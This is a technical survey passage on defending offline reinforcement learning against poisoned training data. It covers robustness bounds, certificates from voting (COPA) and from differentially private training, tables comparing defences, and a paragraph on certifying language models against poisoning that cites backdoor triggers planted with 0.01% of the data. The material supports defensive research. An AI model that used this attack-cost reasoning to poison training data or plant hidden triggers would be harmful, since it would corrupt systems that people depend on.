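Without full coverage, a learner needs to know c. Suppose a log holds 10,000 records of a choice between two actions. Action 1 appears 100 times and always earned 1. Action 2 appears 9,900 times and earned 0.5 on average. If the data are clean, action 1 is better. If an attacker changed 1% of the records, action 1 may never have earned anything. A learner that does well on all clean datasets must choose action 1, and it loses 0.5 if the log was altered in this way. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, but a learner that can still experiment could find out by trying action 1 a few times.

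Later work tightens or extends these bounds. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Yang, 2023) limits the total size of the changes, ζ, instead of the number of altered records. With n runs, corruption adds a loss of order ζd/n in linear MDPs, which matches the lower bound. The algorithm needs data on only one good policy, but it requires ζ as an input. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) gives an algorithm that first learns a model of the environment. With uniform coverage, the algorithm's corruption term is within a factor of H of the lower bound.

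All these guarantees become useless when there are more features than records, as is common with neural networks. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem is still solvable if only s of the d features matter. When the data cover one good policy, its bound grows with √s, while the 2021 bound, as the paper restates it, grows with √d. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, the new bound is about 32 times smaller, ignoring constants. The most accurate estimator is too slow to compute in general, and the fast alternative is more sensitive to corruption.

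### Certificates for a particular dataset

Bounds like these describe how losses scale, but they leave out constants and can't be used to work out how many altered records a dataset can tolerate. In a small model, that number can be calculated from the robustness radius. Suppose the two-state log has 100 records of each state-action pair, with rewards between 0 and 1. Making another policy optimal takes a total reward change of 10, and each record can contribute at most 1. If someone changed the rewards in fewer than ten of the 400 records, "always stay" was also optimal before the change.

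For larger problems, *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) obtains a certificate by voting. It splits the recorded runs into separate groups, using a fixed rule that depends only on the run itself, and trains one policy on each group. In every state, the learner takes the action with the most votes. Adding or removing a run affects only one group, so k such changes can switch at most k votes. Each switch narrows the lead by at most 2, so the action can't change if the lead is more than 2k.

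For example, if 35 of 50 policies vote to brake and 15 vote to continue, the lead is 20 and the decision withstands nine changes. Replacing a run counts as two changes, one removal and one addition, so the decision withstands four replacements. The argument also works in reverse, so a defender who has only the possibly altered data can conclude that the clean data would have led to the same decision.

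This lead is measured in votes, so it differs from an action gap. Fifty policies may all choose an action that is only slightly better than the next best one.

Wu and colleagues also tried adding up votes over several recent steps. This strengthened the certificates in the video game Freeway, where good actions tend to stay the same from one step to the next, but often weakened them in Breakout and in a highway-driving task. When the number of recent steps is fixed, the best untargeted attack on a decision is easy to compute, but finding the best targeted attack is NP-complete.

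These methods guarantee a minimum return by following every sequence of actions that the attacker could cause. This requires a deterministic environment, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the game.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both restrictions by adding noise during training. They use differential privacy, a technique designed to prevent a trained model from revealing any one record. It ensures that changing r records multiplies the probability of any training outcome by at most e^z, plus a small δ. If returns lie between 0 and b, the expected return after an attack is then at least

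e^(−z) × (expected return without the attack − bδ).

With z = 0.69 and a negligible δ, the learner keeps at least half its return. The same reasoning applies to single decisions. If 90% of training runs choose one action and 10% choose another, the first remains more likely as long as 0.9e^(−z) is greater than 0.1e^z, that is, as long as e^z is below 3. More noise makes z smaller for a given number of altered records, but it also makes the learner perform worse.

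The table shows this trade-off for one learning algorithm, DQN. The last column is the number of altered runs that a decision can withstand, averaged over all the decisions in a game.

| Game | Defence | Return with clean data | Change in return | Altered runs withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | None | 20.1 | – | – |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | −18% | 10.1 |
| Freeway | Low noise | 16.9 | −16% | 32.6 |
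| Freeway | High noise | 16.0 | −20% | 102.4 |
| Breakout | None | 385.4 | – | – |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | −15% | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Low noise | 366.6 | −5% | 3.2 |
| Breakout | Medium noise | 320.8 | −17% | 7.6 |
| Breakout | High noise | 268.4 | −30% | 16.9 |

In Freeway, noise clearly protects more than voting does for a similar loss in return. In Breakout, the two protect almost equally well when their losses are similar. The learning algorithm also matters. With a different one, C51, high noise cut the return in Breakout by 74%.

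Liu and colleagues also report that their method guarantees at least half the return in Freeway with 7.17% of the runs poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The difference is less dramatic than it looks, because COPA's guarantee covers the total reward in particular short games, while Liu and colleagues' covers the expected return. The COPA figure must also come from a larger dataset, since Liu and colleagues' Freeway dataset has 976 runs, of which 7.17% is 70 runs but 0.008% is less than one.

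Certificates now exist for language models too. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) computes how many training examples an attacker must corrupt to change any token of a response. It certifies that an agent's tool calls remain valid with 0.5% of the data poisoned. The method also covers models trained on human preferences. For comparison, the paper cites earlier attacks that planted hidden triggers by corrupting as little as 0.01% of the data.

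### Choosing a defence

The choice depends mainly on how an attacker could have reached the rewards or the data.

| What the defender assumes | Defence | Guarantee | Price if nobody tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest L2 reward attack, with a margin of at most ε_D | Infer the possible true rewards and solve a linear program | True score at least equals the altered score | None if all neighbours trail by more than ε_D; otherwise up to half the score in the two-state example |
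| No reward changed by more than η | Ordinary planning | True score at least the altered score minus η | None |
| Limited total reward change in each state | Robust or regularized planning | Best worst-case score within the limit | Half the score in the two-state example, for limits above 1 |
| Limited fraction of records altered, data cover everything | Outlier-resistant regression | Loss grows in proportion to the fraction | None in the long run |
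| Limited fraction altered, data cover some policies | The same, with a penalty for poorly covered actions | Loss grows with the square root of the fraction | A loss that may remain however much data there is |
| Limited number of runs altered | Voting or noisy training | Unchanged decisions, or a minimum return | 5% to 30% of the return in the two games, with DQN |

If someone with full knowledge of the model could have edited the reward table, the inferred-rewards defence can recover a lot, but it assumes the attacker changed the rewards no more than necessary. A defender who doubts that assumption can compute the defence's policy and then check its worst-case score under a simple limit on the size of the changes. In the two-state example, tossing a coin is the best policy both against a minimal attack and when the changes in each state total at most 2, which makes it a safer choice than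 either calculation alone would suggest.

If outsiders supplied some of the records, a limit on how many records they altered is easier to justify than a limit on how much they changed them. Wu and colleagues warn that a certificate based on a limit on the number gives no guarantee if the attacker altered more runs than the limit allows or tampered with the training algorithm.

Collecting fresh data can be more worthwhile than using any of these methods. In the example with 10,000 records, no algorithm could tell whether action 1 was excellent or worthless, but a handful of trusted trials would settle it. The defender should use these trials to test the rarely recorded actions that the proposed policy relies on. Where shared features between actions already protect against small attacks, trusted records of some actions also help to verify the rewards of others.
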